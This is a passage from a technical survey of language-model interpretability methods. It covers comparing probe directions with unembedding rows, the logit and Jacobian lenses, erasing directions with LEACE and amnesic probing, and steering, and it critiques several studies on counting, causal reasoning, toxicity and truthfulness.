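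A contradiction probe should be tested on new topics, to see whether it depends on subject matter, and on new wordings, which can remove the pattern of the crossed design altogether. For example, if the passage says that Anna gave up in 2011 and the answer is "In 2015", the probe cannot detect the conflict from a combination of negative wording and "No". A probe trained on the yes/no cells that also flagged this answer would be responding to something more general. That could still be the answer's low probability, so the transfer examples also need the control for confidence.

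## Measurements of probe directions against the unembedding matrix

A contradiction probe can pass all of these controls without showing how its direction relates to the words the model can output. The most detailed measurements concern simpler targets, such as how many animals a passage mentions or which country a prompt implies. In several cases the probe direction is nearly perpendicular to the relevant rows of the unembedding matrix, but this explains less about the model's answers than it seems to.

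### Counts and digit rows

In *The Right Answer, the Wrong Direction*, Garcia (2026) investigated why language models count badly. Each prompt contained a paragraph and a question such as how many cats it mentioned. Among the digits 1 to 9, Qwen3-8B gave the correct one the highest logit 13.7% of the time, slightly better than guessing.

Garcia's linear probe did far better on the same model. It used ridge regression, which predicts a number from a weighted sum of the coordinates and penalises large weights. At almost every layer, the probe's predictions accounted for over 99% of the variance in the true counts (R² above 0.99). With shuffled labels, R² fell to about zero.

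Garcia then compared the probe's weight vector at each layer with the unembedding rows for the numbers 1 to 20. The average absolute cosine was 0.016, against a chance level of about 0.012, and no layer exceeded 0.032. As a control, Garcia fitted a probe for the token the model was about to predict, and its cosine was 0.115.

| Direction | Rows | Absolute cosine |
|---|---|---|
| Random | Numbers | 0.013 |
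| Count probe, average over layers | Numbers | 0.016 |
| Count probe, highest layer | Numbers | 0.032 |
| Count, difference of means, layers 31 to 35 | Numbers | 0.038 |
| Count probe, varied natural-language prompts | Numbers | 0.015 |
| Predicted-token probe | Predicted tokens | 0.115 |
| Multiple-choice answer probe | A, B, C and D | 0.31 to 0.48 |

The control shows that a probe direction can align with token rows much better than chance. But a cosine of 0.115 is an angle of 83 degrees, so even a direction for the word the model is about to output can be nearly perpendicular to that word's row.

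Garcia's figures are inconsistent on whether the count directions are at chance. Garcia reports no difference from random directions in a permutation test, but elsewhere gives a cosine of 0.027 for the same model, which is 2.2 times the chance level. The cosine for the difference of means is about three times the chance level, although Garcia describes it as near random. For the larger Qwen3-14B, Garcia gives 0.011 in one passage, which is at chance, and 0.006 in another, which is about half the chance level.

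Individual digit rows are also a questionable comparison. If the row for "5" pointed along the count direction, its logit would keep rising as the count went from 5 to 9. To choose the right digit from a single count direction, the rows need to differ from one another by regular steps. For example, with a count of c, the logits could be

logit(k) = k·c − k²/2

For c = 3, the digits 2, 3 and 4 score 4, 4.5 and 4, so "3" scores highest. Which digit wins depends on how the count direction relates to differences between rows, such as "9" minus "1". Garcia found that the digit rows have an average cosine of 0.735 with one another, so much of each row is shared and has no effect on which digit wins. If the count direction had a cosine of 0.032 with "9" and −0.032 with "1", its cosine with their difference would be about 0.09.

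The results on natural-language prompts are the strongest evidence against explaining the failures by the angle. On Garcia's varied prompts, such as stories, recipes and news items, Qwen3-8B chose the right digit 88.7% of the time, yet the cosine was still 0.015. Garcia interprets this as a sign that the same bottleneck persists. But a cosine that is the same whether the model counts well or badly can't by itself explain why the model counts badly.

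### What retraining nine rows fixed

Garcia tested the explanation by retraining only the nine rows for the digits 1 to 9, which contain 36,864 of the model's roughly 8 billion parameters. The table gives accuracy when the answer has to be one of those digits. The last column gives the accuracy of a probe's prediction rounded to the nearest whole number.

| Task | Original rows | Retrained rows | Probe |
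|---|---|---|---|
| Counting animals and objects | 13.7% | 60.7% | 98.7% |
| Counting characters | 49.3% | 98.0% | 96.8% |
| Addition | 93.3% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| Length of a list | 57.7% | 99.2% | 100.0% |

When the repaired model could write freely, its accuracy on the first task was 0%, compared with 7.2% for the original model. Restricting the repaired model's output to digits brought accuracy back to 59.2%.

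Part of the reason is that the digit rows are shorter than average, which tends to keep their logits low. When Garcia tripled the length of these rows without changing their directions, accuracy over the full vocabulary rose from 0% to 26.5%. The original rows achieved 26.8% on the same prompts when the output was restricted to digits. The added length therefore helped digits beat the other tokens, but the rows' directions determined which digit came first.

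Spaces, line breaks and punctuation were the tokens that most often ranked above the digits. A model that outputs a space before the correct digit would fail a next-token test even though it had counted correctly. For example, Qwen3-8B's first token in chat format was the correct digit only 22% of the time, because it usually began with a marker that opens its reasoning, but its complete replies were correct 91% of the time.

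In another experiment, Garcia retrained the unembedding rows on counting examples, and accuracy rose from 24.5% to 51.5%. The rows' cosine with the count probe rose only from 0.007 to 0.028, which is still within the range Garcia calls nearly orthogonal. Retraining the rows is equivalent to fitting a nine-class linear probe to the final activation, so the higher accuracy shows that the count is decodable there, but not that the angle of the original rows caused the errors.

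Garcia got better results by using LoRA to train small additions to the attention weights in every layer, leaving the unembedding matrix unchanged. The model then wrote the correct answer 83.1% of the time without any restriction on its output. The cosine between the layer-2 count probe and the digit rows remained at chance level (0.009 before training and 0.007 after). The model could therefore learn to output the count even though the probe direction at an early layer was still nearly perpendicular to the digit rows. This would be expected if later layers convert the signal, as in the three-dimensional example.

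### Different positions, different readouts

The main count probes had another advantage over the output. Garcia averaged the activations at the tokens that mention the animal, so the probe's input came from exactly the relevant tokens, whereas the output depends only on the activation at the last token. The averaged vector does not occur at any single position in the model.

The logit lens results also depended on position. The lens ranked the correct number highest among the number tokens in at most 23.4% of prompts when applied to the averaged activations, compared with 41.6% at the last token. The mismatch in position does not explain the whole gap, because a probe at the last token already had an R² of 0.993 at layer 2. But a contradiction probe and the model's verdict should be compared at the same position. Otherwise, the probe might succeed at the end of the answer while the output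 fails several tokens later because attention did not carry the information forward.

A probe and a model's output can also disagree for reasons that have less to do with where information is stored. *Cognitive Dissonance* (Liu, Casper and colleagues, 2023) compared probes for the truth of factual statements with the probabilities that models gave in response to questions. Earlier researchers had found the probes more accurate, and some had concluded that the models were lying. The paper found that in many cases the probes' advantage came from better calibration on uncertain answers, and not necessarily from more answers that were both confident and correct. Better calibration means that the probes' probabilities more closely matched how often answers were correct. In some cases, probes and outputs did better on different inputs, and combining them improved accuracy.

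Suppose a contradiction probe is 90% accurate and the model's "Yes" or "No" answers are 80% accurate. The model may have a contradiction signal that its output doesn't use, but the gap could also arise because the probe's threshold is fitted to labelled examples while the model's answers are biased towards "No". Fitting a threshold on the "Yes" minus "No" logit difference to the same examples would show how much of the gap comes from this bias.

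### Probe weights through the logit lens

A researcher can search the whole vocabulary for words related to a probe by applying the unembedding matrix to the probe's weights. Nikankin, Tutek and colleagues (2026) did this in *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* with a probe for whether a step in a solution is important, which, like contradiction, depends on how pieces of text relate. They split models' solutions to mathematical problems into sentence-like steps and counted a step as important if the model needed it to reach the correct answer. The same sentence could therefore be important in one solution and removable in another.

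Probes using activations from all layers predicted importance with at least 80% accuracy. When the team ran each step through the model without the preceding text, accuracy fell by 10 to 20 percentage points. These probes were small neural networks with one hidden layer, so they had no single direction to compare with tokens. For the vocabulary test, the team used a linear probe with a separate weight vector for each layer.

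The logit lens did not return meaningful words for any of the models, datasets or layers. At one layer, for example, the highest-scoring tokens included "Haarlem", "Hughes" and "Cartoon". Nikankin and colleagues suggest that the probes do not use directions that people can easily interpret as vocabulary.

The null result has other possible explanations. Later layers may convert the signal into words, which the logit lens would miss. The lens is also designed for activations, so the probe's pattern or a difference of means would be a better input than its weights. A researcher could also check the method on a concept with an obvious name. If the lens returned "France" for a France probe at the same layer, its failure on the importance probe would be more informative.

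### From the logit lens to the Jacobian lens

The Jacobian lens, proposed in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, accounts for the later layers. It starts from a small change to the activation h_ℓ,t at layer ℓ and position t. This change affects the final activation at the same position and, through attention, at later positions t′. For small changes the effect is approximately linear, so a matrix of derivatives, called a Jacobian, can describe it:

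∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t

Each entry of the matrix gives the effect of one coordinate at layer ℓ on one coordinate of the final activation. The matrix differs between prompts, so the researchers average it across a thousand prompts, all starting positions t, and all positions t′ from t onwards. This gives one matrix, J_ℓ, for each layer.

To read an activation, they multiply it by this matrix and then apply the usual final steps:

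lens(h_ℓ) = softmax(W_U · norm(J_ℓ h_ℓ))

If J_ℓ is the identity matrix, this is the logit lens. Ignoring normalisation, the score of token v is u_v · (J_ℓ h_ℓ) = (J_ℓᵀ u_v) · h_ℓ. The vector J_ℓᵀ u_v is therefore a token direction adapted to layer ℓ. It is row v of W_U J_ℓ and corresponds to the effective token direction in the three-dimensional example.

The two lenses agree closely in the last few layers. In earlier layers, the Jacobian lens often gives meaningful words where the logit lens does not, although its own readouts are mostly noise in roughly the first third of the model. The researchers still found the logit lens useful and say it captures much of the same structure, but less reliably.

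Averaging over prompts can hide effects on relational judgments. If contradiction leads to "Yes" in half the prompts and to "No" in the other half, the effects cancel in the average, even though the signal determines the answer each time. The thousand prompts also resemble ordinary training text, which seldom calls for judging whether an answer contradicts a question. A contradiction direction could therefore affect the model's answers in an experiment that requires such judgments and still have little connection to "Yes" or "No" in the lens.

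### How much of a concept is linked to tokens

Almost any vector may be a weighted sum of these token directions, or of the unembedding rows. The researchers therefore ask how much of a vector they can reproduce using only positive weights and a small number of token directions, usually at most 25.

Researchers tested how much of the vectors for nameable concepts in Claude Sonnet 4.5 token directions could account for. To get each vector, they asked the model to talk about a concept, recorded the activation just before its reply, and subtracted the average activation for 100 other concepts. They then found the combination of 16 token directions that best matched the vector. This combination accounted for a median of only 6 to 7% of the vector's variance, which corresponds to a cosine of about 0.25 with the whole vector.

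A share of this size can arise by chance because the method picks the best 16 directions from a large vocabulary. With 4,096 coordinates and 150,000 isotropic token directions, the 16 that best match a random vector would capture about 6% of its squared length. This chance share falls as the number of coordinates grows. The percentage alone therefore does not show that the token-linked part is special. The evidence for that comes from changing the activations.

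In the first experiment, the model had to think of an item in a category, such as a sport, and then name it. The researchers exchanged the chosen item for another one, such as soccer for rugby. For two token directions v_s and v_t, they wrote V for the matrix with these two columns and found the coefficients c that best reproduced the activation from them. They then swapped the two coefficients:

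h′ = h + V(swap(c) − c)

The swap left everything perpendicular to the two directions unchanged. The same experiment was run with the token-linked parts of the concept vectors and with the remainders, with the changes scaled to the same size. A swap succeeded if the new item was among the model's top five outputs.

The second experiment used questions with an unstated intermediate step. A model completing "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" has to identify the spider before it can answer 8. Swapping "spider" for "ant" in the token directions changed the answer to 6. For 90 such questions, the researchers also built a probe direction for each intermediate concept by averaging activations over prompts that implied the concept in different ways, then subtracting the average for all the concepts. The token-linked part, which now used up to 25 token directions, typically made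 up 10 to 15% of the variance. A swap counted as a success if the answer for the new concept ranked first.

| What the researchers swapped | Naming an item | Question with an intermediate step |
|---|---|---|
| Token directions from the lens | 88% | 60% |
| Token-linked part of the concept vector or probe | 59% | 61% |
| Remainder | 5% | 28% |
| Remainder, with the token-linked coordinates held fixed | no effect | 6% |

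The method partly guarantees the result for naming an item, because the lens selects directions by their average effect on output words. The second experiment is more informative because the model never outputs the intermediate concept. Swapping that concept also took effect at earlier layers than swapping the answer, so it is unlikely that the direction for "spider" worked merely because it contained part of the direction for "8".

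The remainder still changed 28% of the answers in the second experiment. Holding the token-linked coordinates fixed prevented most of these changes, so the remainder mainly worked by causing later layers to write the concept in token-linked form. A contradiction direction could similarly have no resemblance to "No" at the layer where a probe finds it and still lead later layers to produce "No".

The vectors in these experiments represented countries, sports and other concepts with names, not contradictions. The basic lens covers only single tokens. The paper describes extensions to longer expressions, but a judgment about two texts may not correspond to any fixed expression.

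### Properties that work without their names

Some of the researchers' tests distinguish between the model using a property and the property's name appearing in the readout. They gave Sonnet 4.5 a passage that called for an adjective next, and asked either for the next word or for that word's part of speech.

When prompted for the next word, the model output "unacceptable", an adjective, but neither "adjective" nor "adj" appeared among the lens's top ten tokens anywhere in the passage. When prompted for the part of speech, the model output "adjective", and related words appeared in the top ten at three positions in the passage. The result was the same for verb tense. The word "past" didn't appear in the readout when the model continued a passage in the past tense, but it did when the prompt included a question about when the events took place.

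In a test with line lengths, the model continued a passage with lines of a fixed width. It broke its lines at about the right place, although number words were almost absent from the readout. The researchers swapped the token directions for numbers in the forties with those for numbers in the sixties. Across 11 passages, the swap reliably changed the model's answer when it had to state the length of a line, for example from 46 to 65, but did not affect where it broke lines.

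If contradiction behaves like these properties, a model could use it to choose its next words even if "contradiction" never appears in a lens readout. Asking the model whether the answer contradicts the question might make the word appear there.

One experiment comes closer to testing a judgment about how parts of a text relate. The researchers put a French sentence into a Spanish passage and asked the model whether the passage switched languages. At the question's tokens, they replaced the token direction for "Spanish" with the one for "French". The model still answered "Yes", although the same swap changed its answer when it had to name the passage's language. The test used only eight passages. The researchers also didn't make the swap at the passage's own tokens, so the model may have compared the languages before it reached the question.

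A model's judgment can sometimes appear in a lens readout as several related words, even when it has no single obvious name. In one alignment test, Opus 4.5 received fabricated search results and ignored them in its reply. The lens readout at a position inside those results included "fake", "false" and "fraud". A search for contradiction should therefore look for words such as "wrong" and "but" as well as "contradiction". It should also include matched consistent examples for comparison, because these words could reflect only the topic or tone of a text.

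### Does the model compute away from the output axis?

Oskin (2026), in *Off-Axis, On Purpose*, claims more generally that transformers do most of their computation in directions the unembedding matrix discards and write the answer onto the output axis only near the end. The evidence comes from small models with 12 layers and 768 coordinates. Oskin trained nine from different random starting points and analysed the five that trained successfully.

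Oskin passed the update from each attention or feed-forward block through the final normalisation and the unembedding matrix, which gives a vector with one number for each of the 50,257 tokens. Oskin then measured the angle between this vector and the model's final logits. For attention, the angle was between 75 and 96 degrees at every layer. For the feed-forward blocks, it was about 85 degrees through most of the model and fell to about 55 degrees at the end.

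The unembedding matrix can turn an update into large logit changes even when the angle is near 90 degrees. It discards an update only if the update changes all the logits by the same amount, or not at all. Suppose the vocabulary contains only "Paris", "London" and "Rome", and the final logits are (3, 0, 0). An update that contributes (0, 2, −2) raises the logit for "London" and lowers the logit for "Rome", and it is at exactly 90 degrees to the final logits. Removing it leaves (3, −2, 2), and the probability of "Paris" falls from 91% to 73%.

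Oskin's breakdown of the final logits supports this reading. The parts of the updates perpendicular to the final answer promote other tokens, so the unembedding matrix does respond to them. They largely cancel when the model adds them up because they point in different directions.

A separate experiment gives better evidence that the geometry matters. Oskin rotated the vectors that attention passes between positions by 10 degrees towards the output direction. This increased the model's loss 64 times as much as a random rotation of the same size. When each position kept its own rotated vector instead of mixing it with others, the two rotations did almost equal damage. In these models, mixing information between positions is therefore much more harmful when that information lies close to the output direction. Oskin's explanation is that mixing such information blurs together the predictions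 for different positions.

However, models could also predict well without keeping their computation away from the output direction. Oskin trained other models with a penalty that pushed every layer's logits towards the final ones. Six of 15 runs produced usable models, with an average perplexity, a measure of prediction error, of 19.5, compared with 19.2 for the ordinary models. Oddly, their attention and feed-forward blocks made huge contributions to the answer's logit that nearly cancelled out.

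These models are much smaller than those in most contradiction studies and, unlike the models in Garcia's counting study, use the same matrix for input and output tokens. If larger models behave similarly, most of their middle-layer updates are nearly at right angles to the final logits, so it would be unremarkable for a contradiction probe from those layers to be as well.

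## Experiments that remove a direction

To test more directly whether a model needs what a contradiction probe detects, researchers can remove the probe's direction while the model runs. Cosine similarity between directions cannot show this. If the model then treats contradictory and consistent answers alike after the removal, something along that direction mattered. The removal experiments below concern parts of speech, causal questions, toxicity and truthfulness, but not contradiction. Their results depend heavily on which direction the researchers removed, at which layer, and what they compared the effect with.

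### Erasing one direction

To erase a direction, a researcher scales it to length 1, which gives a vector v, and subtracts the activation's component along it:

h′ = h − (v · h) v

The new activation has no component along v and is otherwise the same. The model then runs its remaining layers on h′. A common variant subtracts only the deviation from the average activation μ:

h′ = h − (v · (h − μ)) v

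Mean ablation sets the component along the direction to its average value instead of zero. The two methods differ a lot when the average is far from zero, because a component of zero may then never occur in normal use.

The most accurate probe does not necessarily give the best direction to erase. In the three-dimensional example, erasing the corrected probe's direction only reduces the distance between the class averages from 2 to 1.25, and a newly fitted probe is still right 68% of the time. Erasing the difference of means makes the averages identical, and no new probe beats chance, because the signal lies along that difference (the pattern) rather than along the probe's weights.

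The problem can be much worse in a real model. Erasing a direction removes only a fraction c² of the squared distance between the class averages, where c is the direction's cosine with the difference of means. In the instruction-hierarchy results on Llama-3.1-8B, the average cosine is 0.022, so erasing the corrected probe's direction would remove about 0.05% of that squared distance.

### Removing everything a linear probe can read

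*LEACE* (2023) proves that linear classifiers can do no better than a constant guess if and only if all classes have the same average activation. The "if" part holds because, for a convex loss such as the one logistic regression minimises, a linear classifier's average loss is at least as high as it would be if every activation equalled its class average. When those averages are the same, the classifier cannot use them to distinguish the classes, so setting all its weights to zero is optimal.

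Many edits make the averages equal. LEACE, short for least-squares concept erasure, is the linear edit (with a constant offset) that changes the activations least on average. It rescales the space so that activations vary equally in every direction, removes the directions that correlate with the label, and undoes the rescaling. With two classes, the formula reduces to

h′ = h − [w_C · (h − μ) / (w_C · δ)] δ

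where δ is the difference of means and w_C the corrected probe's weight vector. LEACE therefore measures the signal with the weights and subtracts it along the pattern.

In the three-dimensional example, ordinary erasure of the difference of means sets axis 1 to zero. LEACE sets it to 0.8 times axis 2, which is the best linear estimate of axis 1 from axis 2. Both edits remove all linear information about contradiction, but LEACE leaves more of the unrelated information in place, with an average squared change of 1.36 compared with 2 for ordinary erasure.

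The guarantee does not extend to AUROC. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) points out that a linear score can still have an AUROC better than chance when both classes have the same average. Suppose consistent answers always score 0 on some direction, while contradictory answers score −1 four times out of five and +4 otherwise. Both classes average 0, so logistic regression gives this direction no weight, yet a threshold at −0.5 classifies 90% of a balanced dataset correctly. A model's later layers are also nonlinear, so they may be able to use information that LEACE leaves behind.

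### Amnesic probing

*Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020) tested whether BERT uses the grammatical properties that probes can decode from it. BERT is an older language model that predicts words from the context on both sides. If it uses a property to predict words, removing that property should make the predictions worse.

The team did not yet have LEACE, so they fitted a linear probe to the 768-dimensional activations, erased its directions, and fitted another probe to what remained. They repeated this until the latest probe was at most one percentage point more accurate than always guessing the most common label. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions.

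| Property | Directions removed | Probe accuracy | Commonest label | Word prediction before | After removal | After random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of a phrase | 36 | 85.1% | 59.3% | 94.0% | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| Type of named entity | 133 | 93.5% | 86.1% | 94.0% | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Part of speech, coarse | 264 | 92.3% | 31.8% | 94.1% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Part of speech, fine | 585 | 89.5% | 13.2% | 94.1% | 12.3% | 56.5% |
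| Grammatical relation | 738 | 76.0% | 11.4% | 94.1% | 7.1% | 12.3% |

BERT's activations clearly contain phrase boundaries, but removing them did not hurt word prediction, a result that changed how researchers interpret probes. Probes could decode coarse part of speech about as well as named-entity type, yet removing part of speech hurt word prediction three times as much. Across six properties, Elazar and colleagues found almost no correlation between probe accuracy and the effect of removal, though six are too few to show that there is none.

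Even the result for phrases depends on whether BERT's input includes the words it is predicting. It did in these tests, which explains the 94% accuracy. When the team masked those words, as in BERT's training, removing the directions for phrase starts lowered accuracy from 57.7% to 56.9%, compared with 57.5% for random directions. Elazar and colleagues also suggest that BERT may process phrase boundaries earlier in the network, in which case removing them near the output would be too late to affect that processing.

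The method could also remove far more than intended. Removing 738 directions for grammatical relations left only 30, and removing random directions was almost as destructive. As another control, the team gave the model the correct label back and retrained the output layer. Word prediction recovered fully for coarse part of speech but reached only 73.8% for grammatical relations, so erasing grammatical relations had also removed other information.

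*LEACE* repeats the part-of-speech experiment on BERT with a smaller edit. The older method removed 360 dimensions and still left part of speech decodable above the baseline, while LEACE erased it by removing 17. The older method did the most damage at layer 6, whereas LEACE had only mild effects up to layer 8 and its largest effect at layer 11. Researchers using only the older method would have located BERT's use of part of speech in the wrong layers.

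The paper also applies LEACE at every layer, fitting each edit to activations that the earlier edits have changed. If a later layer restores linear information about the label, the edit at that layer removes it. In LLaMA-7B, the edits raised the prediction error from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte of text, while removing random subspaces of the same size left it at 0.69. In Pythia-12B, the error rose from 0.62 to 3.20 bits per byte. This is worse than the 2.66 bits from predicting each token by its overall frequency, so the edits must have disrupted the model in addition to removing information.

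### What a drop shows, and why there may be none

If erasing a direction changes a model's behaviour more than suitable controls do, later layers depended on information along that direction. That information may be a correlate of contradiction, such as low likelihood, rather than contradiction itself. With the crossed design of questions and answers, LEACE can at least remove the contradiction signal while leaving the question's wording and the answer word decodable.

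Random directions are a weak control because activations may vary little along them. A direction with the same variance as the probe direction, or one for an unrelated property that probes decode equally well, would be a fairer control. Researchers should also check that the model still answers other questions normally, because an edit that makes the model incoherent will also lower its accuracy on contradictions.

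When removing a direction has no effect, the result is harder to interpret. The same information may be present at several token positions, so that erasing it at one changes nothing. Even if it is erased at every position, later layers can attend to the question and the answer again and recompute how they relate. The edit may also come too late, after attention has carried the signal to the position where the model forms its reply.

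The researcher may instead have erased the wrong direction. Suppose again that a later layer in the three-dimensional example copies axis 1 onto axis 3, so that the model answers correctly 76% of the time. Erasing the corrected probe's direction lowers accuracy only to 62%, although that probe is the best detector. Erasing the difference of means lowers accuracy to chance (50%).

The difference of means can also fail. If contradictory answers in the dataset tend to be longer, this direction may mostly represent length. Erasing it makes the class averages equal in that dataset, but most of the contradiction signal remains in new examples where length and contradiction are uncorrelated. LEACE has the same weakness because it also relies on the dataset's averages.

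In informal experiments on refusal and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), logistic regression and the difference of means each produced a direction whose removal did not clearly reduce the behaviour. In Llama-3, both methods' directions detected sycophancy well, and adding either to the activations changed the behaviour. Erasing the difference of means reduced sycophancy, but erasing the logistic regression direction had no clear effect. In Gemma-2, erasing the logistic regression direction reduced refusals, but erasing the difference of means raised them by 3 percentage points. When the experimenter removed the direction of greatest variation within the classes and then refitted the difference of means, erasing the refitted direction lowered refusals by 17 points.

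These experiments covered only two behaviours and have not been formally reviewed, but they show why removing a direction is worth testing separately from steering. Steering tests whether moving along the direction is enough to change the behaviour, but it doesn't test whether the model needs the direction, as removal does.

### Answers that go against common sense

*Causal Tongue-Tie* (Ding and Zhang, 2026) combined probes, erasure and activation patching. It used 80 yes/no questions from CLadder, a benchmark of causal reasoning. Each question came with evidence that opposed common sense, for example that smoking prevents lung cancer, and the correct answer had to follow that evidence. The task resembles judging an answer against a supplied passage.

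Ding and Zhang fitted a logistic regression to questions whose evidence agreed with common sense, using the activation at the last token of the prompt, and tested it on the other 80 questions. In nine models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, the probes' accuracy was at least 0.969. The models' own "Yes" or "No" answers scored between 0.350 and 0.525. The logit lens did hardly better than chance, at 0.500 to 0.583. Ding and Zhang conclude that the models encode the answer the evidence supports but answer according to common sense.

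A simpler explanation for several models' low output scores is that they favored one answer. Two models answered "Yes" to every question, which gives a score of 0.475 because 47.5% of the correct answers were "Yes". The 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model answered "Yes" only 19% of the time. Qwen2.5-7B's answers hardly tracked either the evidence or common sense. A model that falls back on common sense should score well on questions where common sense is right, but Qwen2.5-7B scored just 0.537 on those.

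The probe and the output may not have been tested on the same task. Several probes scored 0.994, which is impossible with 80 examples but matches 159 out of 160. The paper's appendix describes 160 records per group, consisting of each question about whether one thing causes another and the same question with cause and effect swapped. Ding and Zhang acknowledge that the probe's label partly coincides with the format of the question, so a probe might score well by detecting which version of the question was used.

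To deal with this, they wrote controlled questions that separate direct causes from common causes and mere correlation, with 24 for each of six types. In Qwen2.5-14B, the probe classified all of them correctly, and the model also answered them all correctly. These questions therefore support the probe but do not reproduce the gap. Probes trained on one of five wordings and tested on another averaged 0.672, with some results at or below 0.5.

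Whether the models could give the right answer sometimes depended on the prompt's format. Qwen2.5-7B scored 26.3% when asked directly whether one thing caused another and 98.8% when it had to choose between two arrows labelled A and B. The correct arrow is always option A in the description of that format, so a preference for A could have raised the score. Lettered options alone were not enough, since the model scored below 40% when options A and B began with "Yes" and "No".

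### What the erasure and patching results add

Ding and Zhang intervened on layer 27 of Qwen2.5-7B. They subtracted each reversed question's activation from the original's and found the direction along which these differences were largest. They then erased that direction and measured how much the model's next-token distributions for the two versions still differed, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical. They also replaced the whole activation at the last token with one from another question.

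| Intervention | Sample | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Erase the direction from common-sense pairs | 30 pairs | KL divergence fell by 96.3% |
| Erase a direction from pairs with invented words | 30 pairs | KL divergence fell by 31.7% |
| LEACE | 30 pairs | KL divergence fell by 21.6% |
| Erase a random direction | 30 pairs | KL divergence hardly changed |
| Patch in a matched question the model had answered correctly | 42 errors | 24 corrected (57%) |
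| Patch in a random question | 42 errors | 13 corrected (31%) |
| Add the average difference between matched questions | 42 errors | 8 corrected (19%) |

The 96% drop is weaker evidence that the model uses the direction than it appears, because the method makes a large drop likely. Layer 27 is the model's last transformer block, according to the paper's appendix. Only the normalisation and the unembedding matrix come after it, so any difference between the two output distributions must come from the difference between the two activations. The researchers chose the direction to account for as much of that difference as possible. A random direction in the 3,584-dimensional activation space accounts for almost none of it.

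The size of the edit is another problem. On common-sense questions, the activation's component along the direction averaged 26.25, with a standard deviation of 3.79. Erasing the direction sets this component to zero, almost seven standard deviations below its average. LEACE preserves this average, and its effect was less than a quarter as large.

*Erasing the Wrong Thing* notes that, for a two-class label, LEACE removes at most one direction in the rescaled space. LEACE also makes the smallest edit that achieves linear erasure, although Ding and Zhang call it the more aggressive method. If it worked as intended here, 78% of the difference between the output distributions did not depend on linearly decodable information about the label. But it may have worked imperfectly, because it is hard to estimate the covariance of 3,584 coordinates from a small set of questions.

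Changing the component without erasing it had almost no effect on the answers. When Ding and Zhang set it to the average for common-sense questions, accuracy went from 0.500 to 0.512. This edit moved the average component by only 2.16, about half a standard deviation. It also gave every question the same value, and about half the answers should be "Yes", so accuracy would stay near 0.5 even if the direction pushed the model strongly towards "Yes". The share of "Yes" answers is more informative, and it rose from 67.5% to 68.8%, and to 71.3% with a much larger change. Ding and Zhang rightly treat this as a failure to detect an effect, since with 80 questions they could not detect accuracy changes smaller than about ten percentage points.

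The patching result is also weaker evidence than it seems. Replacing the whole activation after the last block makes the model give the other question's answer, whatever the original question was. The patch therefore corrects an error whenever that answer happens to be right for the original question too. With two possible answers, 24 successes out of 42 are consistent with chance, since the paper's 95% confidence interval runs from 43% to 71%. A patch at a middle layer would be more informative, because later layers would still have to combine the new activation with the original question.

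The model uses the erased direction in the sense that the direction contributes to differences between the model's output distributions. This does not mean that the model relies on it to choose between "Yes" and "No". To show that, researchers would need to find a direction whose removal lowers accuracy on questions the model usually answers correctly. The models in this study were close to chance on the main task, so removing a direction could not lower their accuracy much. A test for contradiction should likewise start from examples where the model's verdicts are reliable.

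### Removing the features behind a probe

In *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) removed the computations that feed into the probe's direction rather than the direction itself. They used transcoders, which approximate part of each layer with a large set of features, only a few of which are active at a time. Researchers can then trace how much each feature contributes to a chosen number, usually the logit of the next token. Palit and colleagues also traced contributions to the score of a linear probe, a method they call concept-targeted attribution.

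For each prompt they built one graph of the features that contribute to the probe's score and another of those that contribute to the next token. They then removed the features found only in the probe's graph, only in the token's graph, or in both. The table shows the results for Gemma-2-2B, with 50 prompts per concept.

| Features removed | Toxicity: probe score | Toxicity: next token changed | Truthfulness: probe score | Truthfulness: next token changed |
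|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only in the probe's graph | −60% | 0% | −29% | 25% |
| Only in the token's graph | change below 1% | 100% | change below 1% | 100% |
| In both | −64% | 38% | −93% | 67% |

For toxicity, one set of features affects the probe but not the next token, and another affects the next token but not the probe (a double dissociation). The separation is weaker for truthfulness. Removing the probe-only features changed the next token in a quarter of the prompts, and most of the probe's score depended on features in both graphs.

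Llama-3.2-1B showed the same pattern for toxicity. Its truthfulness result is not a useful test, because the probe was only 55% accurate and had about 11 features of its own. Removing them left its score almost unchanged.

Palit and colleagues conclude that "knowing and saying" rely on separable circuits. But they selected the probe's features for their contribution to its score, so removing those features should lower the score. The selection also partly explains why removing the probe-only features had no effect on the next-token measure, because a feature counts as probe-only if it contributes too little to the next token to appear in the token's graph. The size of the shared group is more informative because the method does not fix it in advance. Removing the same number of active features at random would show how much of the remaining pattern is specific to these graphs.

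The paper's examples for truthfulness are statements such as "The capital of Japan is Tokyo", which do not require the model to say whether they are true. The next token after such a statement need not depend on its truth, so a model could use truthfulness whenever a question requires it and still show a dissociation in this experiment. A corresponding experiment on contradiction would need prompts that require the model to say whether the answer contradicts the question. If removing the probe-only features left that verdict unchanged, this would be better evidence that the model does not need them to state it.

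Palit and colleagues also claim that the model itself keeps its four concept directions nearly perpendicular, citing a maximum absolute cosine of 0.069. But they measured this after Gram–Schmidt orthogonalisation, which subtracts from each direction its components along the earlier ones. For example, the directions (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6) have a cosine of 0.8, but the procedure turns the second into (0, 0.6), which makes the cosine 0. It would make almost any pair perpendicular, so only cosines measured before the procedure could support the claim.

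According to the appendix, the attribution graphs used the raw difference of means, so this error may not affect the removal results. But even a correct measurement of the angles between the toxicity, sentiment, reasoning and truthfulness directions would not show that any of them is separate from the directions that determine the next token.

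## Experiments that add or move along a direction

Steering adds a multiple of a direction to the activations instead of removing it. For a direction v̂ of length 1 and a strength α, it replaces the activation h at chosen layers and positions with

h′ = h + α v̂

Adding a contradiction direction may make a model answer "contradiction" more often just by making it more likely to output that word, without changing how it relates the two texts. This appears to have happened in the most detailed attempt to steer models towards detecting contradictions.

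### How a constant shift changes verdicts

Suppose a model has to label pairs of texts "contradiction" or "entailment", where entailment means that the second text follows from the first. Let u_C and u_E be the unembedding rows for the two labels. Leaving normalisation aside, the gap between their logits at the final layer is

g = (u_C − u_E) · h

and steering changes it to

g′ = g + α (u_C − u_E) · v̂

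Steering the final activation is equivalent to adding the same constant to one label's logit for every pair of texts. Steering at an earlier layer can affect examples differently because later layers combine the steering vector with the rest of the activation.

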